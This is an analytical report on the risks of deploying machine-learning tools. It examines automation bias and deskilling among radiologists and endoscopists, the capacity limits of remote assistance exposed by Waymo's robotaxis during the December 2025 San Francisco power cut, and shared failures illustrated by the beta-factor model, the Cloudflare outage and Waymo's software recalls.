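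Taib's team tested an error that is harder to notice, in which the tool fails to mark a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that mammogram readers fixed their gaze on these cases less often and for less time when the tool had not flagged them. This suggests that some readers looked less carefully, rather than seeing the cancer and deferring to the tool.

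The suggestions in both experiments were wrong far more often than a deployed tool's should be, in 12 of 40 test cases in one and 28 of 60 in the other. Sánchez therefore takes the results as evidence that readers are susceptible to wrong suggestions, but does not use them to estimate the effect in daily practice. The true effect could be smaller, because readers take more care when a patient's life is at stake. It could also be larger, because a deployed tool should make fewer errors and so give readers less reason to be suspicious.

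AI can also direct attention to the right place. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* describes a study in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI support, they were more accurate and spent more time looking at areas that contained real lesions. In the study of cancer prevalence, by contrast, AI support led the radiologists to miss 39 cancers they had found without it and find 16 they had missed. It also reduced the number of healthy women they wrongly recalled from 124 to 53, so the tool made them more reluctant to recall anyone as well as less sensitive to cancer.

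The strongest evidence on whether the benefits of AI outweigh the harm from over-reliance comes from MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial mentioned earlier, which randomised 105,934 women. Sánchez reports that 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group developed cancer between screening rounds, compared with 1.76 in the ordinary group. That difference could be due to chance, but screening with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for ordinary screening, with the same specificity. Any over-reliance evidently did not cancel the benefit. The result applies to one well-run programme and one tool, and even though detection improved on average, readers using AI could have missed some cancers they would have found without it.

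### Does using AI erode skill?

The most direct evidence of a decline in unaided work comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using an AI polyp detector in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the detector was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

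The researchers measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. This adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). On days with AI, the rate was 25.3 percent. AI therefore appeared to help compared with AI-free days in the same period, but not compared with the doctors' earlier work. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may have overestimated the benefits of AI because doctors in their comparison groups had already become less attentive. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this idea is hard to support without checking whether those doctors had used AI.

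The study was observational, so it cannot establish why detection rates fell. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The patients may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustment missed, and busier doctors may have spent less time looking, which the study did not record. The centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, which could partly reflect a return to normal after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

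Even if AI caused the decline, three months seems a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI, which could happen much faster.

A Norwegian trial offers some support for a temporary effect, since AI helped less experienced doctors while they used it but had no clear lasting effect on them or on experienced doctors. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after its removal. For less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9, 39.5 and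 36.3 percent, but after adjustment for differences between the doctors, their rate after removal was no better than before AI.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that they measured performance after the AI had been removed, while the Polish team measured it when doctors were switching between days with and without AI. The two findings could also be consistent, because the Norwegian data don't rule out a fall nearly as large as the Polish one. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, the detection rate would have fallen from 28 to about 23 percent.

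Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, also found no decline. For three years, half of the examination rooms at one Japanese hospital had AI. In the rooms without it, doctors with high detection rates continued to improve and those with low rates showed no significant change. But doctors also gain experience over three years, as Pedersen and colleagues observe, and this could hide a loss of skill due to AI.

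### Vehicles and control rooms

Accidents during road tests show that a human monitor may provide little protection. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the person employed to watch the road had been looking at a phone. It also criticised Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which removed the colleague most likely to notice that the operator was distracted. Even attentive people cannot always prevent a crash. At the National Academies workshop, Missy Cummings described a case in which people could oversee automated vehicles but could not intervene to prevent one from crashing.

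A control room usually allows more time, but its problems can be harder to see. Markussen and colleagues warn that software faults do not always trigger an alarm and that operators may not notice small deviations from normal. These weaknesses are serious in a plant that runs close to its safety limits. Their account draws on general research into automation. Comparable experiments on machine learning tools in working control rooms are scarce, so it would be unwise to apply the percentages from mammography to a refinery. However, several kinds of research support the general mechanism, in which people monitor a source less closely when it is nearly always right.

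### What wide deployment adds

During a pilot, staff have years of experience working without the tool and may still use the old method on most shifts. Bainbridge noticed the same advantage in early automated plants, where operators relied on skills they had learned under manual control, and warned that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

Suppose a control room has 40 operators and replaces its four longest-serving ones each year. If everyone starts using a tool at the same time, then after five years half of the operators will never have worked without it, and after ten years all of them will be in that position. New staff will also have fewer colleagues who can explain why an output looks wrong. Hatim Rahman of Northwestern University told the National Academies workshop that over-reliance, combined with less human contact, can break down the transfer of expert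 knowledge.

*Ontological deskilling* describes how delegating tasks in medicine could erode skill, because it takes away the repetition and correction through which people learn a task and stay good at it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* adds that trainees who learn only with AI may never learn to recognise its errors, but acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of skill loss among ultrasound operators.

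The only direct comparison of trainees here, by contrast, favoured those who had trained with AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six Polish doctors, three of whom had trained with AI. In each doctor's first 1,000 examinations after training, all done without AI, those three found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients, compared with 30.3 percent for the others. They also spent about a minute longer on each examination, perhaps because frequent alerts had taught them to look carefully. The study included 6,000 patients but only three doctors in each group, so ordinary differences in talent or teaching could explain the result. Still, a tool that points out what a trainee has missed may teach better than one that supplies the answer.

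Staffing plans can make reliance permanent. In MASAI, AI reduced the number of screen readings by 44 percent. If a programme cut its reading staff by the same proportion, each remaining reader would face almost 80 percent more work whenever the model was unavailable. By then, many readers might have little recent experience of reading without AI.

Habits can also spread between tools. Markussen and colleagues worry that people who use language models for harmless office work will get used to the models' faults and carry this attitude into riskier tasks. They offer no measurements, but the concern is reasonable for a company that gives the same assistant to its accountants and its maintenance planners.

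### Training and explanations

Telling staff that AI makes mistakes does not reliably protect them from being misled by it. Sánchez describes a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half received unaltered advice from a language model, and the other half received advice with serious errors in three of six cases. The second group reasoned less accurately, so the course did not prevent the harm. It may have reduced it, but the trial could not test this because every doctor had taken the course.

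Explanations could help operators spot a model's bad reasons, but many methods calculate them after the prediction, as approximations of what the model did. Sánchez notes that different methods can contradict one another about the same output and that a persuasive explanation may increase trust in wrong answers as well as right ones. Explanations can still help some people, and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports larger benefits among less experienced readers in a breast-imaging study.

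Markussen and colleagues argue that in offshore work, deep knowledge of the physical process is usually far more valuable than knowledge of the algorithm. An operator who knows how pressure and temperature should move together can recognise an impossible result without knowing how the model produced it. They also recommend comparing the tool's output with information from a separate source. This comparison is a stronger safeguard than an explanation from the same model, provided the tool and the other source do not share sensors or data.

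### Reading first and inserting test cases

Another remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the tool's. This prevents the tool from influencing where they look first, although they can still change their minds. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The method therefore reduces over-reliance partly by increasing under-use, and its value depends on which error does more harm. It also takes time, so it may suit a second reading of a mammogram better than an emergency.

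Managers can also insert test cases with known answers into ordinary work. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. If a radiologist normally sees one cancer in every 1,500 images that the model has cleared, adding one test cancer per 100 images would make cancers about 16 times as common. The prevalence study suggests that this could improve detection but also cause more false alarms. If specificity fell from 98 to 95 percent in a clinic that screens 10,000 people, the clinic would refer about 300 more healthy people.

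Test cases may be more useful for measurement than for keeping staff alert. If the organisation inserts cases that the model misses, it can estimate how often staff miss them too, which is the second term in the joint miss formula. With 40 such cases, staff who miss 10 percent would overlook about four and staff who miss 60 percent about 24, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The cases must be realistic, because if staff can recognise a test, the results will only reflect how they perform when they know they are being watched.

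Changing the model's decision threshold can reduce dependence on human vigilance. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract on the British eye-tracking study, recommends setting thresholds for AI-assisted reading. If readers search less carefully when the AI flags nothing, a threshold that seems best for the model alone may lead to too many misses when the reader and AI work together, and a lower one may be safer.

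### Practice without the tool

Aviation has long used regular manual practice, but its benefits depend on what people practise. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying skills were rusty but largely intact. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without the map display and working out which instrument had failed. A control-room drill in which staff only press the old system's buttons would therefore miss much of the skill they need.

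The colonoscopy studies offer little support for simply alternating days with and without AI. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did almost half of their examinations without it, yet the decline appeared in those examinations. If AI caused the decline, that much regular practice did not prevent it. Practice may work better with feedback on what the person missed, but none of these studies tested that combination.

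Sánchez proposes regular audits of unassisted work but notes that nobody yet knows how often to hold them or how small a decline they could detect. An audit would need about 820 examinations before the tool's introduction and another 820 afterwards to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one. A hospital network could collect that many from a group of doctors, but collecting them from one doctor would take a long time. The network would also have to record the first set before wide deployment, because no unaffected baseline would remain afterwards.

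## When human checks run out of capacity

Even alert, well-trained staff can fail as a safeguard if cases reach them faster than they can deal with them. Many machine learning tools handle the cases they score confidently and rely on people for the doubtful ones. For example, a screening model may refer unclear X-rays to a radiologist, and a driverless car may refer a confusing junction to a remote operator.

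Vehicle operators call this last arrangement remote assistance. Unlike a remote driver, the person usually does not steer or brake. According to *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), staff at Aurora, a driverless-truck company, can only offer a truck information or advice, which it follows only if it can find a safe way to do so. Waymo's reply to the same Senate inquiry describes a similar system, in which agents take requests from a shared pool rather than watch particular cars, and typically spend a few seconds on each request.

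### Request rate times handling time

The amount of work that reaches these staff is:

workload = request rate × handling time

Multiplying the number of requests per hour by the handling time in hours gives the number of people the requests would keep constantly busy. Suppose a company runs 1,000 vehicles, each of which asks for help once every four hours, and a request takes 30 seconds to answer. That makes 250 requests an hour, a workload of about 2.1 agents. If something makes each vehicle ask every five minutes, there are 12,000 requests an hour and the workload rises to 100 agents.

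A company needs somewhat more staff than the workload figure because requests arrive unevenly. In a standard queueing model, with random arrivals and varying handling times, two agents would fall steadily behind on an ordinary day. With three agents, a vehicle would wait 16 seconds on average, and with five, less than a second. A manager with five agents would have good reason to think the service was comfortably staffed.

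| | Pilot with 20 vehicles | Wide deployment with 1,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on duty | 2 | 5 |
| Workload on an ordinary day | 0.04 agents | 2.1 agents |
| Workload if every vehicle asks every five minutes | 2 agents | 100 agents |

The pilot could just about cope with the bad day, so it would not reveal the problem. In the large fleet, the queue cannot grow forever, because a vehicle waiting for an answer does not ask again. But five agents can answer only 600 requests an hour. If each answer lets a vehicle drive for five minutes, only about 50 vehicles can be moving at any moment once the queue has built up. The other 950 stand still, waiting an average of 95 minutes for each answer.

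A power cut or a snowstorm makes many vehicles uncertain at once, for the same reason. This resembles a common-cause failure, since a single event multiplies the doubtful cases and overwhelms the people who check them. Planners who staff for average demand assume that vehicles get into difficulty independently. If that were so, this fleet would produce more than ten requests in about one minute out of 250, and the 200 requests a minute seen on the bad day would practically never occur.

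In hospitals, human checks can run out of capacity over weeks. The software upgrade in Grampian roughly tripled the breast-screening model's recall rate. If a clinic that normally recalls 200 women a week, and can examine 250, had to recall 600, its waiting list would grow by 350 every week. Some tools create this pressure in normal use, as the Epic sepsis model would have at Michigan by generating alerts in 18 percent of hospital stays.

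### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune. Traffic signals went dark across much of the city, and officials advised residents to stay at home.

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxis, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns. Sometimes, however, a car first asks a remote agent to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo, this caused no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions.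 Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and stepped up efforts to park its cars or call them back to their depots. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still off.

The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In over 96 percent of these, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which cannot be right if only 829 were in the area.

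The city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. arrived 40 minutes late because a disabled Waymo car had stopped it on the way. Another Waymo car completely blocked a street that a fire crew needed to reach a burning building. Seven of the incidents blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes.

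Waymo's telephone line for emergency services, another human check, also ran out of capacity. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called it 31 times and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call took 53 minutes. There had been a warning six months earlier, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls during another emergency without getting an effective response.

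The city's evidence has limits. SFMTA acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of stranded cars from those of the power cut, which raised emergency calls by about 40 percent. Most of those calls had nothing to do with driverless cars. But busy staff probably left many incidents unrecorded. For example, Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved themselves, while the city documented at least four such incidents.

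Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, posted three days after the power cut, traces the requests to a protocol that the company introduced as a precaution during its early deployment. The protocol had worked in smaller outages. On that Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but their requests came in a spike that created a backlog. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in San Francisco at the time, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The precaution had been little burden in a small fleet but became a hazard in a large one, and Waymo revised it only after it failed.

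Waymo then made two changes. A sudden rise in requests about dead traffic signals now triggers an internal alert, so staff can respond sooner. The company can also mark a region as having a power cut, which gives cars there the context to cross dark junctions with fewer requests. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing in March 2026 that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

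### A failure of management or of design

Before Waymo published its explanation, outside experts told Axios they suspected a loss of cellular service had cut the cars off from their agents. Philip Koopman, however, told Fortune that the cars' software had probably not failed. He saw the incident as an "operational management failure", because the company could not deal with so many robotaxis needing help at once. He also said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having problems.

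Waymo's later account supports Koopman's point about the lack of capacity. The case for stopping earlier is also fairly strong. Nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension, and there had been earlier signs of trouble. Firefighters sent to the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car out of the way, and dispatchers were ringing the hotline from about 3 p.m. Suspending the service did not clear the streets, however. Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, presumably because cars on their way to a depot also had to cross dark junctions.

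Both management and the car's design were at fault. A car without an answer was designed to wait where it was, even in a traffic lane. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that a car which pauses in an active lane when a human driver would not should arguably count as level 3 on the industry's automation scale. A level 3 system relies on a person to take over when it cannot continue, while a level 4 system has to reach a safe condition by itself. Smith also speculates that poor sorting and assignment of requests may have made the delays worse than a staff shortage alone would have.

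Koopman's description is accurate but incomplete, because the number of agents Waymo needed depended on two software rules: when a car sends a request to an agent, and what it does while it waits. A company that leaves the first rule to its engineers and staffing to its operations department can easily miss the problem, since each group may be doing its own job well.

### Fewer requests, more unaided decisions

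Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the request rate. In the hypothetical fleet, if marking the affected region cut each vehicle's requests from one every five minutes to one an hour, the fleet would need about eight agents instead of 100. This is far cheaper than employing another 90 people, and it works within minutes.

The drawback is that cars make more decisions without a human check. If confirmation prevents one dangerous crossing per 1,000 dark signals, skipping it for 7,000 crossings in a day would lead to about seven dangerous crossings. If it prevents one per 100,000, the expected number is 0.07. Outsiders cannot tell which rate is closer to the truth. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose even how often their staff step in to help.

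The loss may be small. Waymo told the senator that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent replies. Agents also make mistakes. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US, describes a car in Austin that stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and sent a query about whether the bus had active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody crashed. An agent with hundreds of requests waiting would probably make more errors of this kind.

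But confirmation may be most useful in the conditions where Waymo is now removing it. A junction in a city-wide blackout is full of impatient drivers, so a low error rate at isolated dead signals might not hold there. Since the instruction goes to every car in the region, a mistake in handling such junctions would be repeated at hundreds of them. For dark signals, Waymo's remedy still seems right on balance, because the traffic rule is simple and the backlog did demonstrable harm. It helps much less with surges that have other causes. Gridlock involving Waymo vehicles returned during the city's celebrations on 4 July 2026, and the mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

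### Alarm floods in control rooms

Industrial plants have struggled with this problem for decades. A control system raises an alarm when a measurement crosses a limit, so one disturbance can set off hundreds of alarms within minutes. Under ANSI/ISA-18.2, the American standard for alarm management in process plants, an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes is very likely acceptable, and about two is the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood.

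Alarm rates rose far above this before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994. An electrical storm had upset the plant that morning. In the last 11 minutes, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, or about 125 each per ten minutes. The refinery had also given most of its alarms high priority, which made the important ones hard to pick out. Britain's Health and Safety Executive made the case a standard lesson in alarm design.

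A remote agent who needs 30 seconds per request can answer 20 in ten minutes, twice the rate that counts as an alarm flood in a control room. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the agent answers a narrow question, while the operator has to work out what is wrong with the plant and fix it. But in both cases, peaks need to be measured as well as averages. The standard also recommends that a plant spend less than 1 percent of its time in alarm floods, which still allows about 88 hours a year, mostly at times when the plant will tend to be in trouble.

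Machine learning can add to these floods. A model that monitors 200 pumps might raise an alarm for each pump about once in ten days, giving the operator some 20 alarms a day, well within the standard. If a brief drop in voltage makes 60 of the pumps vibrate abnormally, 60 alarms arrive together. The same drop during a pilot on ten pumps would have produced three alarms.

Engineers reduce alarm floods by grouping or suppressing alarms caused by an event the operator already knows about. Marking a region as blacked out works similarly, because one piece of information replaces hundreds of questions. Both methods can also hide real faults. If one of the 60 pumps had a failing bearing, its alarm would disappear with the others.

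### Planning for the surge

The simplest protection is spare capacity, but in the invented fleet 95 of the 100 agents would be idle on most days. Sharing agents among cities costs less, provided that surges in requests stay local. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles. If 829 cars each asked for help every five minutes and each answer took 30 seconds, they would need 83 agents, more than Waymo has on duty worldwide. Waymo's real request rates may be much lower, and not all 829 cars were out at the same time. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), the company told the hearing that it can bring in more agents as demand rises, but its representative could not say how many it had added for surges.

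A company can also reduce demand when its staff are busy. The robotaxi company Zoox told Senator Markey in a letter that it monitors how busy its agents are in real time and, if necessary, will make fewer vehicles available, call in more staff or move work to another centre. These measures work best when trouble builds up slowly, because a sudden blackout affects cars that are already on the road.

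Priority rules take little effort to introduce and can greatly shorten the most urgent waits. Suppose that 48 of the 950 stranded vehicles in the invented fleet are blocking an emergency route. Five agents who answered those first could clear them in about five minutes, compared with an average wait of 95 minutes if they took requests in order. Smith notes that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so agents may also have to free particular cars first. Agents can only do this if the company knows which cars are in the way, so the city's emergency services asked Waymo to connect their "avoid the area" messages directly to its software. Waymo would not commit to this at the hearing. SFCTA reports that Waymo has since created a form of triage for operational problems.

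Every vehicle or model also needs a safe fallback if no one answers. Interiano writes that an Aurora truck whose request goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars can likewise pull over if they lose their connection, but in San Francisco many still had a connection and were waiting for a reply. With a time limit, cars would treat a long silence like a lost connection. Some would still end up in the way, because city streets have fewer places to pull over than freeways do. In a clinic, the equivalent rule might send an unclear X-ray through the ordinary two-reader process, which is safe only if the clinic still has enough readers.

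The last option is to limit the size of the fleet. If c agents are available in a surge, each vehicle makes r requests an hour and each request takes s hours, the largest fleet they can support is:

N = c / (r × s)

Twenty agents who each take 30 seconds to answer a request can support 200 vehicles if each vehicle sends a request every five minutes, or 2,400 if each sends one an hour. Reducing the request rate therefore allows a much larger fleet, as long as the rate stays low in an emergency.

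Koopman and Missy Cummings want robotaxi companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. SFMTA asked for emergency plans that scale with the fleet, while Waymo argued that the power cut raised no safety issue for the commission to address. New state rules, announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), go some way towards the city's position. Companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds, direct their cars out of a closed emergency area within two minutes of a message, and report immobilised vehicles. The department can also restrict a company's fleet size when public safety requires it.

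Those reports will show how often cars get stuck, but a regulator using the formula to set a limit would also need the request rate in a disaster that has not happened yet. Koopman suggests that Waymo hold mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials. A drill in which a few dozen cars lose all their signals at once would at least replace the guess for r with a measurement.

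## One model at many sites: shared faults and updates

The San Francisco power cut put hundreds of cars in difficulty at once. A fault inside a tool can also cause widespread failures, without any outside event. If every site in an organisation runs the same model or receives the same update, all the sites can fail together, even though each seems reliable on its own.

### The same average, a different worst day

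Suppose a company uses a tool at 100 sites, and the tool is down at each site on one day in 100. In one case, the causes are local, such as a broken cable, so the outages are independent. In the other, a shared fault takes the tool down at all 100 sites on the same day. Each working site has enough spare capacity to take on a tenth of another site's work.

| In an average year | Independent failures | Shared failures |
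|---|---|---|
| Site-days lost | 365 | 365 |
| Days with at least one site down | 231 | 3.7 |
| Most sites down on any one day | About 5 | 100 |
| Site-days of work that no other site can cover | Almost none | 365 |

Availability is 99 percent in both versions, so a manager who looked only at the average would see no difference. A shared failure stops all 100 sites at once, so none can cover for the others. When nine sites fail independently, the other 91 have just enough spare capacity to cover for them, and ten or more independent failures on one day would happen about once in 36,000 years.

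Shared failures are more dangerous than separate ones when sites depend on one another or on the same limited resources, as hospitals do when they divert patients to their neighbours. If each site can instead fall back on its own staff, 100 failures on one day may do no more harm than 100 spread over the year, and engineers have far fewer faults to trace.

### The beta-factor model

Most equipment suffers from both local and shared failures. Nuclear engineers developed a simple way to combine them in the 1970s, the beta-factor model. The factor β is the proportion of a unit's failures whose cause also disables its duplicates. If each of two units fails with probability p when needed, then:

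P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers failures with a shared cause, and the second covers independent failures that happen at the same time. The table shows how many times per million demands all the units fail together, if each unit on its own fails once in 100 demands.

| Number of units | β = 0 | β = 1% | β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Two | 100 | 198 | 1,081 |
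| Three | 1 | 101 | 1,001 |

With a β of 10 percent, a second unit reduces failures about ninefold instead of a hundredfold, and a third adds almost nothing. Engineers commonly use values between 1 and 10 percent for hardware. Two copies of the same model normally give the same answer to the same input, so β is 100 percent for errors in the model itself, and the second copy protects only against local problems such as a failed computer.

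A faulty update usually affects every site on the same day, but a flaw in the model may not, because the sites receive different inputs. Even if only 5 percent of the failures in the 100-site example came from shared causes, all the sites would go down together about once every five and a half years.

A one-year pilot at three sites would record about 11 site failures but would have an 83 percent chance of missing the shared fault. Adding sites would not reveal the fault any sooner, unlike the independent hazards described earlier, which appear sooner as exposure grows. A bad central update happens as often with three sites as with 100, but it does much more damage with 100.

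The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every unit, but many real faults affect only some. Estimating β also requires records of joint failures, which few organisations have in sufficient number for their machine learning tools. The model is more useful for testing how much a safety claim depends on units failing independently than for predicting when the next outage will occur.

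### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

The American company Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and blocking attacks. In November 2025, an error in a file used by one of its machine learning models disrupted most of the network's traffic for about three hours. The company published a detailed account the same day (Cloudflare, 2025).

The model gives every request a bot score, which indicates whether a person or an automated program sent it. Websites can use the score to block unwanted programs. A configuration file lists the traits of a request, called features, that the model uses to calculate the score. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network, because attackers change their methods quickly.

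At 11:05, engineers changed the access permissions on the database used to generate the file, to improve security and reliability. The program that built the file queried the database for a list of columns without specifying which part to search. It had received each column once before the change, but now it also received duplicates from underlying tables that had been hidden from it, and it copied them all into the feature file.

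The software that routes traffic had room for 200 features, well above the 60 or so in use. The new file exceeded this limit, and the software crashed instead of rejecting it. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but that would have given only about 120 features, so the number of entries must have more than tripled. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, measured error responses during the outage, and they fit Cloudflare's explanation.

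Some customers were still using an older version of the routing software, which kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots therefore turned away real visitors. In a hospital or control room, wrong scores could be more dangerous than a crash, because staff notice a crash immediately but may act on wrong scores for hours.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors reached customers, but the cause took much longer to find. Engineers were introducing the permission change gradually, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it. The network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal fault. The team suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's public status page, which ran on another company's systems, also went down by coincidence.

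By 13:37, the engineers were confident that the file was the trigger. At 14:24 they stopped distributing new files and sent out an earlier version, and by 14:30 most traffic was flowing normally. As customers returned, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the company's control panel until about 15:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

Diagnosis took 129 of the 182 minutes between the first errors and the main recovery, while the final repair took about six. Rolling out the permission change gradually gave little protection, because the resulting file went everywhere within minutes. The gradual rollout also made the cause harder to find.

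The outage did not come from a fault in the model or its training, and an oversized settings file for any other program could have caused the same crash. The outage is therefore not evidence about how often models make the same mistake at many sites.

The Cloudflare fault is still relevant to the safety of deploying machine-learning models. The file existed only to supply the model, and Cloudflare updated it often so that the model could keep up with attackers. An organisation that installs a model also takes on the hazards of its data feeds, settings and update system. If it assesses only the model's accuracy, it will overlook faults of this kind.

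### Waymo's school-bus repair

Waymo's recalls are a closer test because the software's driving decisions were at fault. In the United States, a recall is a manufacturer's formal report of a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the vehicle-safety regulator. Waymo owns its cars and can usually fix such a defect by sending them new software, without returning them to a garage.

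In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains the first fault. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. In mid-September 2025, the company widely deployed a release that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The danger came from the interaction between the two, as in the loss of the Mars lander. A car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out.

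The first known case was on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November Waymo sent a repair to all 3,067 affected systems. It filed the recall on 10 December. The company knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault but no collisions.

Incidents continued after the repair. The Austin school district reported another on 1 December, according to CBT News. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

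That does not by itself show that the repair failed. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the repair, whereas NHTSA counted later incidents over almost a year. If violations fell from ten a month to three, there would be 20 in the two months before the repair and 27 in the following nine months of school, so most would come after it even though the rate had dropped by 70 percent. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a summary of the regulator's filing.

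The later incidents are still troubling, because Waymo had traced the defect to a particular release and reported that its update fixed it. These incidents may have had several causes. In the January 2026 case described earlier, a remote agent gave the car a wrong answer. Five other passenger vehicles passed the same bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Human drivers make this mistake too, but they make it separately, whereas a software release can make thousands of cars more likely to make it in the same week.

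### Closed lanes and the California freeway ban

In spring 2026, some of Waymo's cars entered freeway lanes closed for construction. One did so in Phoenix on 11 April and five more on 19 April, driving past signs that closed the ramps. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active roadworks. These 13 entries, which Waymo lists in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), happened on three days. A common cause would be expected to produce such clusters, since cars with the same software are likely to misread the same kind of closure in the same way.

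Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated them between 16 and 29 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better and give them more weight relative to other hazards. Waymo began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

The problem had returned by autumn. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, cites a new recall filing that describes at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but a few days later three more cars entered lanes marked off with cones. The California Department of Motor Vehicles cited an incident on 5 November in which three cars entered such lanes on Route 101 near Burlingame, so either there were two such events or one of the dates is wrong.

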